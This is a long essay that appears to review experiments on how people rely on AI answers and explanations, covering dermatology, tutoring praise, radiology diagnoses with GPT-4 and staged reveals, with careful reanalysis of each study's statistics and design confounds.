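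Even the contrast between the two groups is uncertain. The text was 2.9 points ahead of the label for lay people and 8.1 points behind it for physicians, a difference of 11 points with a standard error of about 6.7. More importantly, lay people chose between two answers while physicians had to produce a diagnosis themselves, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from medical training.

The same difference in tasks affects the study's most prominent finding, that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy hardly changed when the label was wrong, whatever the explanation, but they had little accuracy to lose because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Lay people started at about 70% and lost 21.1 points with reasoning text, or roughly 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by about 3.5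 points. The experiment had little chance of detecting a loss that small, because each group had an average of 19 physicians, who each saw two or three wrong labels.

The physicians also resisted much of the good advice. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while copying every AI label would have given them about 79%. Their accuracy was about 60% when any of their three diagnoses counted, so some of them evidently listed the AI's suggestion second or third, and they may have had good reasons to. But a group that ignores most right labels will also avoid many wrong ones, even if it can't tell them apart.

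The medical students are a fairer comparison with the physicians because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

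The measure does not distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing all of the two or three relevant cases, and so would usually count as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would miss them even more often. The higher share of students who count as deferential could therefore reflect less knowledge, more deference or both.

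This also weakens the claim that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Deferential lay people were less accurate than the others before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%). But that gap is less than one photograph out of 12, and the initial score includes the two photographs the AI got wrong. People who got one of those two right by themselves and kept their answer both raised their initial score and avoided the "deferential" label.

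### Tutors and dermatologists

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 experts (trained tutors) and 48 non-experts (from an online panel) to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Under the study's guidelines, for example, "Good job" is poor praise, while praising a specific effort is good. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and Chen and colleagues selected the cases so that 80% of its labels were correct. Everyone judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, including one without AI.

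| | Tutors, label only | Tutors, reasoning text | Others, label only | Others, reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Underreliance | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

As in the dermatology study, reasoning text made people follow both right and wrong labels more often. Both increases were significant across the conditions with and without text (p = 0.004 for each), but accuracy did not change significantly. Applying the calculation used for the skin photographs gives a similar answer. For tutors, the text added 5.0 points when the AI was right and subtracted 9.0 when it was wrong, so its advantage would disappear at an AI accuracy of 9.0 / 14.0, or 64%. For the other participants, it would disappear at 69%. These estimates are also uncertain, but in both studies the conclusion about whether the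 text helps would change at an error rate that some experimenters have used.

Tutors overrelied less than the others when they saw only the label (p = 0.034). With reasoning text, the gap halved and was no longer significant. But the gap was large again (71.8% against 83.9%) when people saw the text together with highlighted words, so it is doubtful that a written argument makes experts less sceptical.

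The tutors' scepticism also didn't help them overall. They rejected more right labels than the others did, and because the AI was right four times out of five, they lost more accuracy this way than they gained by rejecting wrong labels. They were no better at the task without AI, scoring 69.6% against 71.4% for the others, so a job title is evidently a poor substitute for measuring how well people do the task alone. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, and age could explain some of the difference in how they treated the AI.

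Specialists can benefit from explanations. An earlier study in *Nature Communications*, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that specialists were more confident and trusted the AI more when it gave explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013). Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The study compared two phases of work by the same people, so practice may have contributed to the gain. But these specialists, unlike the primary care physicians, knew enough to get most cases right and could compare each stated feature with what they saw in the image.

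### Who answers first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's label may be less willing to change their minds. Xu and colleagues randomised the order, so they could test whether the order matters.

The order of events made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people in the human-first order ended 0.5 points ahead of those in the AI-first order (p = 0.650), and physicians ended 2.0 points behind (p = 0.572). For lay people, the interval rules out a difference of more than about 3 points. For physicians, it extends from 9 points behind to 5 points ahead.

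Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing the AI first leads to worse results when the AI is wrong. They base this on the share of deferential participants, which among lay people was higher in the AI-first order for all four displays, by 8.4 points on average. None of the four differences was significant alone (p = 0.067 to 0.170), but with about 620 people in total, the average is roughly two standard errors from zero, so it is reasonable to suspect a real effect on deference. That effect would still be compatible with equal accuracy in both orders, because people who defer more accept more right labels as well as more wrong ones.

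The evidence on physicians is much thinner. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, describes clinicians as noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI first. The largest difference was 19 points, among physicians who received reasoning text, but each group had only about 19 people, so the difference was three or four physicians. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, it was 12.1 points and not significant (p = 0.150). Among physicians who received only the label and confidence, the order made almost no difference.

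The lay results of +13.4 and −21.1 points come from people who had already committed to an answer, which most people who consult a chatbot have not done. If seeing the AI first does increase deference, both effects would be larger in ordinary use. The same concern applies to staged reveals, which ask people to commit more than once.

### Long series of questions

Participants may also rely more on the AI because they are tired or bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, note that studies reporting overreliance often gave people 20 to 50 tasks in a row, which is unlike much real work. To test whether this matters, they asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of the person described from five options. An AI suggested an answer, with or without highlighted words, and was wrong once in every block of five biographies.

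As the series went on, people spent less time on each biography and agreed with the AI more often. In the group that did everything in one session, time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Overreliance rose by about 1.5 points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. If the rise is steady, a study with 50 tasks will report about 6 points more overreliance than the same study stopped after ten.

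Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the task less tiresome. Half the groups did ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, which they could complete on their phones. This did not reduce overreliance, which again rose over the series when people saw highlights and fell slightly when they didn't. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome as the long one. People might also come to trust an AI that is usually right, in which case overreliance would rise at work too. With about 12 people in each of the four groups, the experiment is too small to show which explanation is correct.

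Long series can't be the only cause of overreliance. Lay people in the dermatology study gave up many right answers within 12 photographs, and Palod and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong answers in a series of only eight problems. A general drift towards agreement also affects people both with and without explanations, so it biases the comparison between them only if one group tires faster. Reading explanations might tire people faster because it takes more time. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors took about 6 seconds per response with the label only and 10 with reasoning text.

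Better pay might keep people attentive. The reward for a right answer affected overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. But Zhang and colleagues offered everyone the same bonus, so their data can't show whether a larger one would slow the drift.

The timing of the errors could matter too. Zhang and colleagues spread the AI's mistakes evenly over the series. Chen and colleagues made sure that the first five labels in every condition were right, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. That may have raised overreliance on the AI when it made mistakes later. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same labels, with the mistakes early for one group and late for the other.

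## Why is an explained answer more than the same answer with reasons added?

Researchers who add an explanation to an AI's label want to attribute any change in people's decisions to the explanation. This is difficult with a language model because it usually writes the label and the explanation together. Asking for an explanation may change the label, and the explanation may reveal the label even when researchers hide it.

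### Four combinations of label and text

Let *Y*(*a*, *t*) be the accuracy we expect from people who see label *a* and text *t*, with a 0 for whichever of the two the experimenter withholds. People working alone score *Y*(0, 0), and people in the label-only condition score *Y*(*a*, 0). Four quantities follow:

- the label's effect: *Y*(*a*, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)
- the text's added effect, once people have the label: *Y*(*a*, *t*) − *Y*(*a*, 0)
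- the text's effect alone: *Y*(0, *t*) − *Y*(0, 0)
- the interaction: *Y*(*a*, *t*) − *Y*(*a*, 0) − *Y*(0, *t*) + *Y*(0, 0)

The interaction is the effect of adding the text to the label minus the effect of the text alone. It is positive if the text helps more when people also see the label, perhaps because it helps them check the label. It is negative if the label and the text help in partly the same way.

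Suppose a law firm tests two versions of the paragraph about the non-disclosure agreement. Version A says only that clause 4 limits disclosure to employees. Version B adds, "So the contract forbids the sharing."

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 60% |
| Label only | 70% | 70% |
| Text only | 64% | 76% |
| Label and text | 76% | 76% |
| Label's effect | +10 | +10 |
| Text's added effect | +6 | +6 |
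| Text's effect alone | +4 | +16 |
| Interaction | +2 | −10 |

The extra sentence makes no difference to people who already have the label, but it gives the label to those who don't, so they do as well as people who see both the label and the text. Someone who compared only the text-only groups would conclude that version B's reasons are four times as useful, although both versions give the same reasons.

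The text's added effect doesn't have this problem, because both groups being compared know the label. A firm deciding whether to print reasons under the label therefore needs only those two groups. The text-only group tests whether the reasons contain evidence people can use without being told the answer.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested all four combinations of label and explanation, though the explanations were highlighted words rather than written reasons. Groups of 80 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, some with help from a simple model that was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 51.1% with no help, 61.9% with the model's label, and 72.5% with the label and a heatmap of the words that most influenced it. The heatmap alone raised accuracy only slightly, but it added 10.6 points when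 people also had the label, so the interaction between the two was apparently positive.

Most of the gain probably came from people following the AI more, not from the heatmap helping them check the label. People who saw both followed the label 78.7% of the time. Someone who follows an 87%-accurate AI that often, without being able to tell its good advice from its bad, will score about 71%. Even a heatmap of randomly chosen words made people follow the label more (73.4% of the time), though less than the real one did.

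### Reasons give the answer away

Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the AI's answer, or label, so a reader can follow it without weighing the reasons. The term is common in research on automated scores for explanations, where a second model tries to predict the AI's answer from its explanation. *RORA* (2024) points out that restating or paraphrasing the label makes this prediction easier without explaining anything. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) notes that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. A clear explanation may well mention the answer, but the second model's success is then weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

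Experiments with people have the same problem whenever they include a text-only group. Lai and Tan could largely avoid it because of the kind of explanation they used. Their model gave each word a positive or negative weight, depending on which answer the word favoured, and the heatmap showed the size of the weight but not its sign. Written reasons have no sign to hide, and a good reason for an answer makes that answer more likely, so an attentive reader can usually infer it. Even if the researcher deletes "So the contract forbids the sharing", a legal assistant who reads that clause 4 limits disclosure to employees, and that consultants are not employees, will still work out the label. Cutting the paragraph down to "See clause 4" would hide the label, but it would also remove the reason.

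*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested explanations that nearly gave away the answer. People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat, and some saw only a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." Anyone who noticed the avocado in one of the pictures had the answer. On average, people who saw only the sentence achieved 42% of the improvement still possible after an earlier question on the same fact, compared with about 15% for people without AI help. In a separate experiment, people who saw both the AI's recommendation and the sentence achieved 34%.

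Gajos and Mamykina's AI was always right, so people would make the same choice whether they inferred the AI's answer from the explanation or worked out the true answer themselves. But the researchers also asked a later question about each fact. People who had seen only the explanation did better on it than people who had received no explanation, while people who had seen both the explanation and the AI's recommendation did not. Inferring the AI's answer would have given no advantage on the later question, so at least some of the people who saw only the explanation must have used the fact itself.

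The opposite problem arises when people can't tell which answer the explanation supports. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The explanation listed how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against the AI's prediction. About 100 people saw the prediction with this evidence, and about 100 saw only the evidence. The AI was right about six of the 12 houses.

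| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82% | 59% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Overreliance fell by 20 points, but agreement with right predictions fell by 23, so the drop in overreliance doesn't show that reasons work better without a prediction. In a follow-up in which people explained their choices, those who saw only the evidence often ignored it and judged the house from its features. Le and colleagues think hiding the prediction made the evidence too hard to interpret, because people didn't know which price it was for.

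Another group saw the evidence for all three prices. They agreed with wrong predictions at about the same rate (53%) but with right ones much more often (76%), and gave more accurate probabilities than either of the other groups. However, this design changed the text as well as hiding the label, and people could still guess the AI's answer by looking for the price with the strongest support. For one house whose correct price was high, the evidence clearly favoured medium, and every participant in this group who explained their choice picked medium.

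Written rationales from language models raise the same difficulty. In *Graphionale* (2026), people answered 15 questions, then read a model's rationales, which gave no explicit recommendation, and could revise their answers. Five of the rationales were for wrong answers. Even with the recommendation removed, a wrong revision on one of those could come from someone who weighed the argument and found it convincing, or from someone who spotted the intended answer and copied it.

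### What else changes with the text

Text-only groups are rare, and most studies compare the label-only condition with an explained label. If asking for reasons changes the label from *a* to *a*′, the comparison has two parts:

*Y*(*a*′, *t*) − *Y*(*a*, 0) = [*Y*(*a*′, *t*) − *Y*(*a*′, 0)] + [*Y*(*a*′, 0) − *Y*(*a*, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the text. The second is the effect of switching labels, which is also a confounder when the group with explanations gets its labels from a more accurate model.

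Older explanation methods rarely cause this problem because they explain a prediction the model has already made. Alufaisan and colleagues used one model's predictions with and without explanations, so the AI's accuracy could differ between groups only through the random choice of cases. They checked and found no meaningful difference (p = 0.90). With language models, researchers can prevent the problem by keeping the answer the same and varying only the accompanying text, as Palod and colleagues did with their exam problems.

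Even when the label stays the same, adding an explanation can change other things, such as how sure the AI sounds. The label "contradicts" alone expresses no doubt, while an explanation may include "probably" or "clearly", and people may respond to that word rather than to the argument. In a chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the model's confidence and the reader's expertise were each associated with better use of the model's suggestions. Higher-quality rationales were associated with fewer rejections of correct suggestions, but also with more acceptance of incorrect ones.

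Text also adds length and reading time, which a neutral summary of the same length could control for. It can also give people facts they didn't have, as the sentence about avocados did. Such a fact helps the reader, but it would be just as useful in a reference book, so it doesn't show that people benefit from learning how the AI reached its answer.

### The radiology experiment

Several of these changes occurred together in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, each of whom diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had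 no AI. The others saw text from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted in three ways:

| | Standard | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt asked for | A diagnosis | A list of diagnoses, with explanations | A diagnosis, explained step by step |
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first of five), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
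| Radiologists' gain over control, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the standard group by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the AI's output.

But the step-by-step group also had more accurate labels, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with that prompt and on 15 with the standard one. The standard group was not a true label-only condition either. According to the paper's abstract, its output was a diagnosis without explanation, but according to the methods section, it could include a brief rationale or a paraphrase of the case.

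The example that Spitzer and colleagues print shows that several things could change at once between a standard output and a step-by-step one. The patient had uveal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye, which had spread. The standard output describes the mass in the eye and the signs of cancer elsewhere, then concludes that this is metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma". The step-by-step output names metastatic ocular melanoma in its first sentence, lists six supporting points and says that the findings strongly support the diagnosis. Both outputs give reasons, but the step-by-step output gives them after the diagnosis instead of before it, and its diagnosis is more specific and sounds more confident.

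If short reasons help, including them in the standard group makes 7.2 points an underestimate of what reasons add to a bare label. But the additional correct diagnosis makes it an overestimate.

### How much could one more right diagnosis add?

Each of the 20 cases is worth 5 percentage points, so correcting one label can't add more than that. Radiologists in the standard group followed 89% of correct diagnoses. If none of them would have solved the case with a wrong label, correcting it adds 0.89 × 5 = 4.4 points. If a third of them would have solved it anyway, the correction adds (0.89 − 0.33) × 5 = 2.8 points. Better labels could therefore account for roughly 40% to 60% of the 7.2-point difference.

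This estimate assumes that the two prompts produced equally good labels on the other 19 cases. They could instead have differed on five cases, with only the step-by-step prompt right on three and only the standard prompt right on two. The contribution would then also depend on how hard those five cases were.

Combining the published rates with the group sizes gives these counts:

| | Standard | Step-by-step |
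|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 (89%) | 340 of 368 (92%) |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 (28%) | 28 of 92 (30%) |

Participants answered correctly on cases where GPT-4 was also correct in 320 of the standard group's 480 answers (66.7%) and 340 of the step-by-step group's 460 (73.9%). This 7.2-point difference is the entire reported gain. The step-by-step group did better because it received more correct diagnoses from GPT-4 and followed slightly more of them.

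Radiologists in the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, so there is no sign that step-by-step reasons helped them catch errors. A benefit is still possible, because the 2-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6 points, even if every answer is independent, and the groups saw partly different wrong diagnoses.

The comparison with the differential diagnosis group gives more support to the paper's claim about catching errors. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists in that group followed it 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if it wasn't. But both formats gave reasons, so this comparison can't show what reasons add. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options discourages people from thinking of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the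 first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

### Adjusting for the better labels

Spitzer and colleagues knew that GPT-4's accuracy differed and tried to correct for it in two ways. The first was a regression that held constant whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group still did better than the standard group, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.66 times as high (p = 0.016). At those odds, a radiologist who would otherwise be right 89% of the time would be right about 93% of the time.

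The regression is evidence that better labels don't account for the whole difference, but it has weaknesses. It treats all correct diagnoses as equivalent, however specific or confident they are. It also holds the explanation's correctness constant, which removes part of the effect a researcher might want to measure, because a prompt that produces better reasons has improved the explanation. An ordinary logistic regression treats every answer as independent, although each radiologist gave 20 answers and everyone saw the same patients, so the p-value may be too small.

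The second correction kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. The published percentages fit a set of eight cases:

| Group | Accuracy on the matched cases |
|---|---|
| Control | 77.6% |
| Standard | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step | 94.0% |
| Differential diagnosis | 95.8% |

Here, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. Their 4.4-point lead over the standard output has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are consistent with both no benefit and a 7-point benefit. The differential diagnosis group, which did worst of the three AI groups overall, did best on these cases. That suggests its poor overall result came largely from GPT-4's less accurate first suggestions rather than from the format.

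Spitzer and colleagues object that this restriction removes the cases where AI support made a larger difference. It removes 12 of the 20 cases, but it has to exclude those where only some groups had a correct diagnosis, because they confound the comparison. A more serious limitation is that accuracy this high suggests GPT-4 was right on nearly all of the remaining cases, so they can't show whether reasons help people reject a wrong diagnosis.

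When another regression adjusted for the length of GPT-4's text, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the step-by-step group's lead over the standard group fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The paper gives no significance test for the 2.5-point difference. Part of the benefit may therefore come from longer text or more time on the case. But the step-by-step outputs were about three times as long as the standard ones, with little overlap, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of length from that of format.

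Each analysis is relevant to a different question:

| Analysis | Step-by-step compared with standard | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted comparison | +7.2 points (p = 0.040) | Which prompt led to better diagnoses on these 20 cases? |
| Regression on correctness | Odds 1.66 times as high (p = 0.016) | Does the format matter when the output is equally correct? |
| Eight matched cases | +4.4 points, not significant | Does the format matter when GPT-4 does equally well in every format, here mostly by being right? |
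| Regression on length and time | +2.5 points, no test given | Does anything remain after allowing for longer text and more time? |
| Response to wrong diagnoses | 30% followed, against 28% | Do step-by-step reasons help people reject errors? |

### The case for letting accuracy vary

Spitzer and colleagues defend the difference in accuracy as intentional and "a key strength" of the study. A doctor who asks a language model to explain its diagnosis step by step gets both the reasons and the diagnosis that prompt produces. For a hospital choosing between the two prompts, more accurate diagnoses are part of the benefit, so adjusting for the difference in accuracy would understate it.

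This is a good argument for the unadjusted comparison, but it supports a conclusion about prompts rather than reasons. The 7.2-point difference alone doesn't show whether most of the gain comes from better diagnoses or from the reasons. If most of it comes from better diagnoses, the hospital could use the step-by-step prompt but show doctors only the final diagnosis, saving them from reading nearly 200 words per patient. If most of it comes from the reasons, hiding them would lose most of the gain.

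Even the conclusion about prompts is uncertain. GPT-4's own accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts (p = 0.705), and with the study's settings, another run could have produced different diagnoses. The interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points accounts for variation among radiologists, but not for how much the result might change with other patients or another set of outputs. Spitzer and colleagues also expect that the choice of prompt may affect accuracy less in future models.

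A fifth group could have seen only the final diagnosis from each step-by-step output. Its members would have seen the same 16 correct diagnoses as the step-by-step group, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance would have come from the reasoning text.

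## Can the answer and the reasoning be shown separately?

Researchers can separate the label from the reasons in three ways. They can give different groups the same label with and without reasons, show the same person the label first and the reasons afterwards, or show the reasons without the label.

### Answering three times

In a staged reveal, each person answers before seeing the label, after seeing it, and again after seeing the explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report an experiment of this kind. (The paper is the revised version of *The Persuasion Paradox*, and this experiment preceded its group comparisons on puzzles and LSAT questions.) The participants were 27 master's students, who went through three steps for each visual puzzle:

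1. The student picks one of eight options without help and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.
2. The AI's label appears, and the student can change both the answer and the rating.
3. The explanation appears, and the student can change both once more.

Each student did two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels and reasoning text. In the other, DCNet supplied the labels and the explanations were heatmaps.

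| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the label | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The label raised accuracy by 12.8 points (p < 0.001). The explanation did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.960), but confidence rose only after it appeared (p = 0.010). Someone who compared only the first and last stages would have credited "explained AI" with a gain of nearly 12 points, although the label produced all of it.

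Staging also makes small experiments more precise, because it compares each person with themselves. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 decisions. If the explanation switched 20 of them between right and wrong, the estimate of its net effect on accuracy would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing two separate groups of 103 decisions each would give a standard error of about 7 points.

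The rise in confidence is harder to interpret because the third stage was also the student's third look at the puzzle, and people may become surer of an answer just by returning to it. A control group could get a third stage with nothing new on the screen, and any rise in confidence there would be due to the extra look.

### Which decisions did the experiment include?

Cohen and colleagues ended a block once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's label four times. They also split the 206 decisions by whether the label was right, and the published percentages fit these counts:

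| | Decisions | Right after the label | Right after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 108 | 70 | 67 |
| AI wrong | 98 | 33 | 33 |

Explanations did not appear to help students catch errors here. The AI was right in only 52% of these decisions, although the screen showed students a past accuracy of about 76%.

The appendix describes the 206 decisions as ones in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's label. If so, the first answers were wrong in all 108 cases where the AI was right, and the 37% of first answers that were right, about 76, would all have come from the 98 puzzles the AI got wrong. That would be a surprisingly high success rate on hard puzzles, so the description or the counts may be wrong. If both are correct, the label made students abandon more than half of their right answers, and the 12.8-point gain is what remained after that large loss.

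### Highlights after a first answer

In a two-stage study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, each participant judged up to six statements about contracts. After 30 to 70 seconds, a button appeared that participants could press to see the AI's label and confidence. They had to spend at least 90 seconds on the contract before giving a first answer. In one version of the task, highlighted words then appeared and participants answered again.

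People could therefore give their first answer with or without seeing the label. In the versions without explanations, they revealed it for an average of only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six contracts. Someone who changed their answer after the highlights appeared may or may not have seen the label.

The researchers also compared versions of the task, and the result reverses depending on the comparison group. All three versions below offered the label on request.

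| Version | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no highlights | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Feedback | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |

Compared with the first version, the highlights seem to make people right 9.7 points more often when the AI is right, and no less often when it is wrong. But that comparison includes the effect of the feedback, which could teach people how much to rely on the AI. Compared with people who had only the feedback, people who also had highlights were right 2.8 points more often when the AI was right and 12.1 points less often when it was wrong.

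Neither of these differences is reliable. The rates for wrong labels are consistent with 7 right answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so the 12-point drop reflects a difference of only three correct decisions and has a standard error of about 11 points.

Some of the AI's apparent mistakes may have been defensible readings of the contract, so people who accepted them may not have missed an error. In a follow-up, 43 people judged only statements that the AI had mislabelled according to the dataset, after being warned that the AI was probably wrong. One of the researchers then rechecked 29 of their answers and changed the official answer in 11 cases, which raised the participants' F1 score on those cases from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured the participants, because the researcher changed an answer only when the participant's reasoning seemed right.

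The follow-up also suggests that an explanation can be useful when its label is wrong. Participants said more often that the highlights helped them find the relevant part of the contract than that the highlights revealed flawed reasoning.

### What staging changes

A staged reveal measures what an explanation adds after someone has responded to the AI's answer. This may differ from the explanation's effect when both appear together. Suppose a legal assistant starts with the right answer and then switches to the AI's wrong one. An explanation shown after the switch has to persuade the assistant to switch back, whereas one shown with the AI's answer would only have had to prevent the switch.

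Giving an answer first may also make people reluctant to change it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person judged 15 students, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right about 11 of them. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 42.9% of the time, and they switched less often if they had spent longer on their first answer. The extra time may have made them more attached to that answer or given them better reasons for it.

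Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern with confidence. Students adopted a conflicting label 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence in their first answer lowest, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it highest. People who see the label immediately may never form such a firm opinion. In their dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues found no clear effect of the order on final accuracy, but the order could still affect how people use explanations.

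Repeated questions may influence people too. Someone whom a researcher asks again after each new screen may take it as a hint to reconsider.

Finally, people may not read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Among people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

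The problem is probably smaller than the 87% suggests. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, they spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

Cases where the AI agrees with the person can dilute an explanation's measured effect. If the AI disagrees with people 40% of the time, and an explanation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in those cases and changes nothing in the others, the overall gain is only 2 points. Showing the answer and the reasoning in stages lets researchers examine the disagreements separately.

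Separating the answer from the reasoning doesn't make different kinds of explanation comparable, however. Spillner and colleagues found that the odds of switching to the AI's suggestion were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as without one (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). But the people with written explanations took part in a second round, which used a different AI, so the explanation may not have caused the whole difference. Among people with no experience of AI, those given written explanations switched to wrong suggestions (73.3%) almost as often as to right ones (76.7%).

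Researchers can test how much staging distorts behaviour by randomly assigning some people to see everything at once. If the explanation has the same effect on final answers in both formats, staging probably caused little distortion.

### Explanations without the AI's answer

If people see the AI's explanation without its answer, they have to use the explanation or ignore the AI. Gajos and Mamykina included this design in their nutrition study, along with one in which people gave a first answer before seeing any help. The table shows how much of the possible improvement people achieved, on average, on a question with AI help and on a later question about the same fact. The last column is for questions where people learned only whether their answer was right.

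| What people saw | People | With AI help | Later question | Later question, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| The same, after a first answer | 268 | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation only | 221 | 42% | 34% | 14% |

Answering first didn't help people learn from the explanation, so the gain in learning still appeared only without a recommendation (p = 0.0007).

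Each row is a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to rows. Most people in the first experiment were volunteers, and most in the third were paid crowdworkers. But a replication of the third experiment with volunteers gave the same results, so the type of participant is unlikely to explain the difference between rows. The layout might explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other designs.

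People who read only the explanation had to work out which meal it favoured, and this effort may be why they remembered the fact. People who enjoy demanding thinking improved more on the later question than others (39% against 26%, p = 0.02).

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) used reasoning text from three language models that were often wrong. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's reasons without its answer label, and answered again. Five people did this for each text, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called a text "useful" if the answer went from wrong to right, "not useful" if the final answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right.

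| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, yes or no | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| Science, multiple choice | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

These shares don't show whether the texts helped overall, because "not useful" includes both people who stayed wrong and people who abandoned a right answer. On the yes-or-no questions, final accuracy was 17.8 + 47.2 = 65.0%. The texts' effect on that accuracy could have been anywhere from a 17.8-point gain, if they misled nobody, to a 17.2-point loss, if everyone in the "not useful" category had started out right.

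The 17.8% also understates how often people corrected wrong answers, since almost half the questions had no mistake to correct. At most 52.8% of the first answers were wrong, so people corrected at least 17.8 / 52.8, or about a third, of those wrong answers after reading the text.

Annotators rated whether each explanation gave away the model's answer, and GPT-3's explanations did so more often than those of the two smaller models. Of all the pairs of properties that Joshi and colleagues examined, being grammatical and giving away the answer was associated with the largest increase in usefulness.

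But people can't have been copying the label most of the time. A copied answer is right exactly when the model is right, so widespread copying would have tied people's results closely to the model's accuracy. In fact, knowing whether the model was right removed only about 4% of the uncertainty about which category a text would fall into. The figure was 11% for GPT-3, which could mean either that people sometimes copied the label or that GPT-3 gave better reasons when its answer was right.

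Joshi and colleagues also tested the texts on related questions, some of which had the opposite answer. For example, a text comparing the areas of the Kremlin and Disneyland can help people answer both whether the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland (yes) and whether it is bigger (no). Someone who had only picked up a "yes" from the text would get the second question wrong. People generally did better on related questions after reading texts from the useful category, so they seem to have learned more than the answer.

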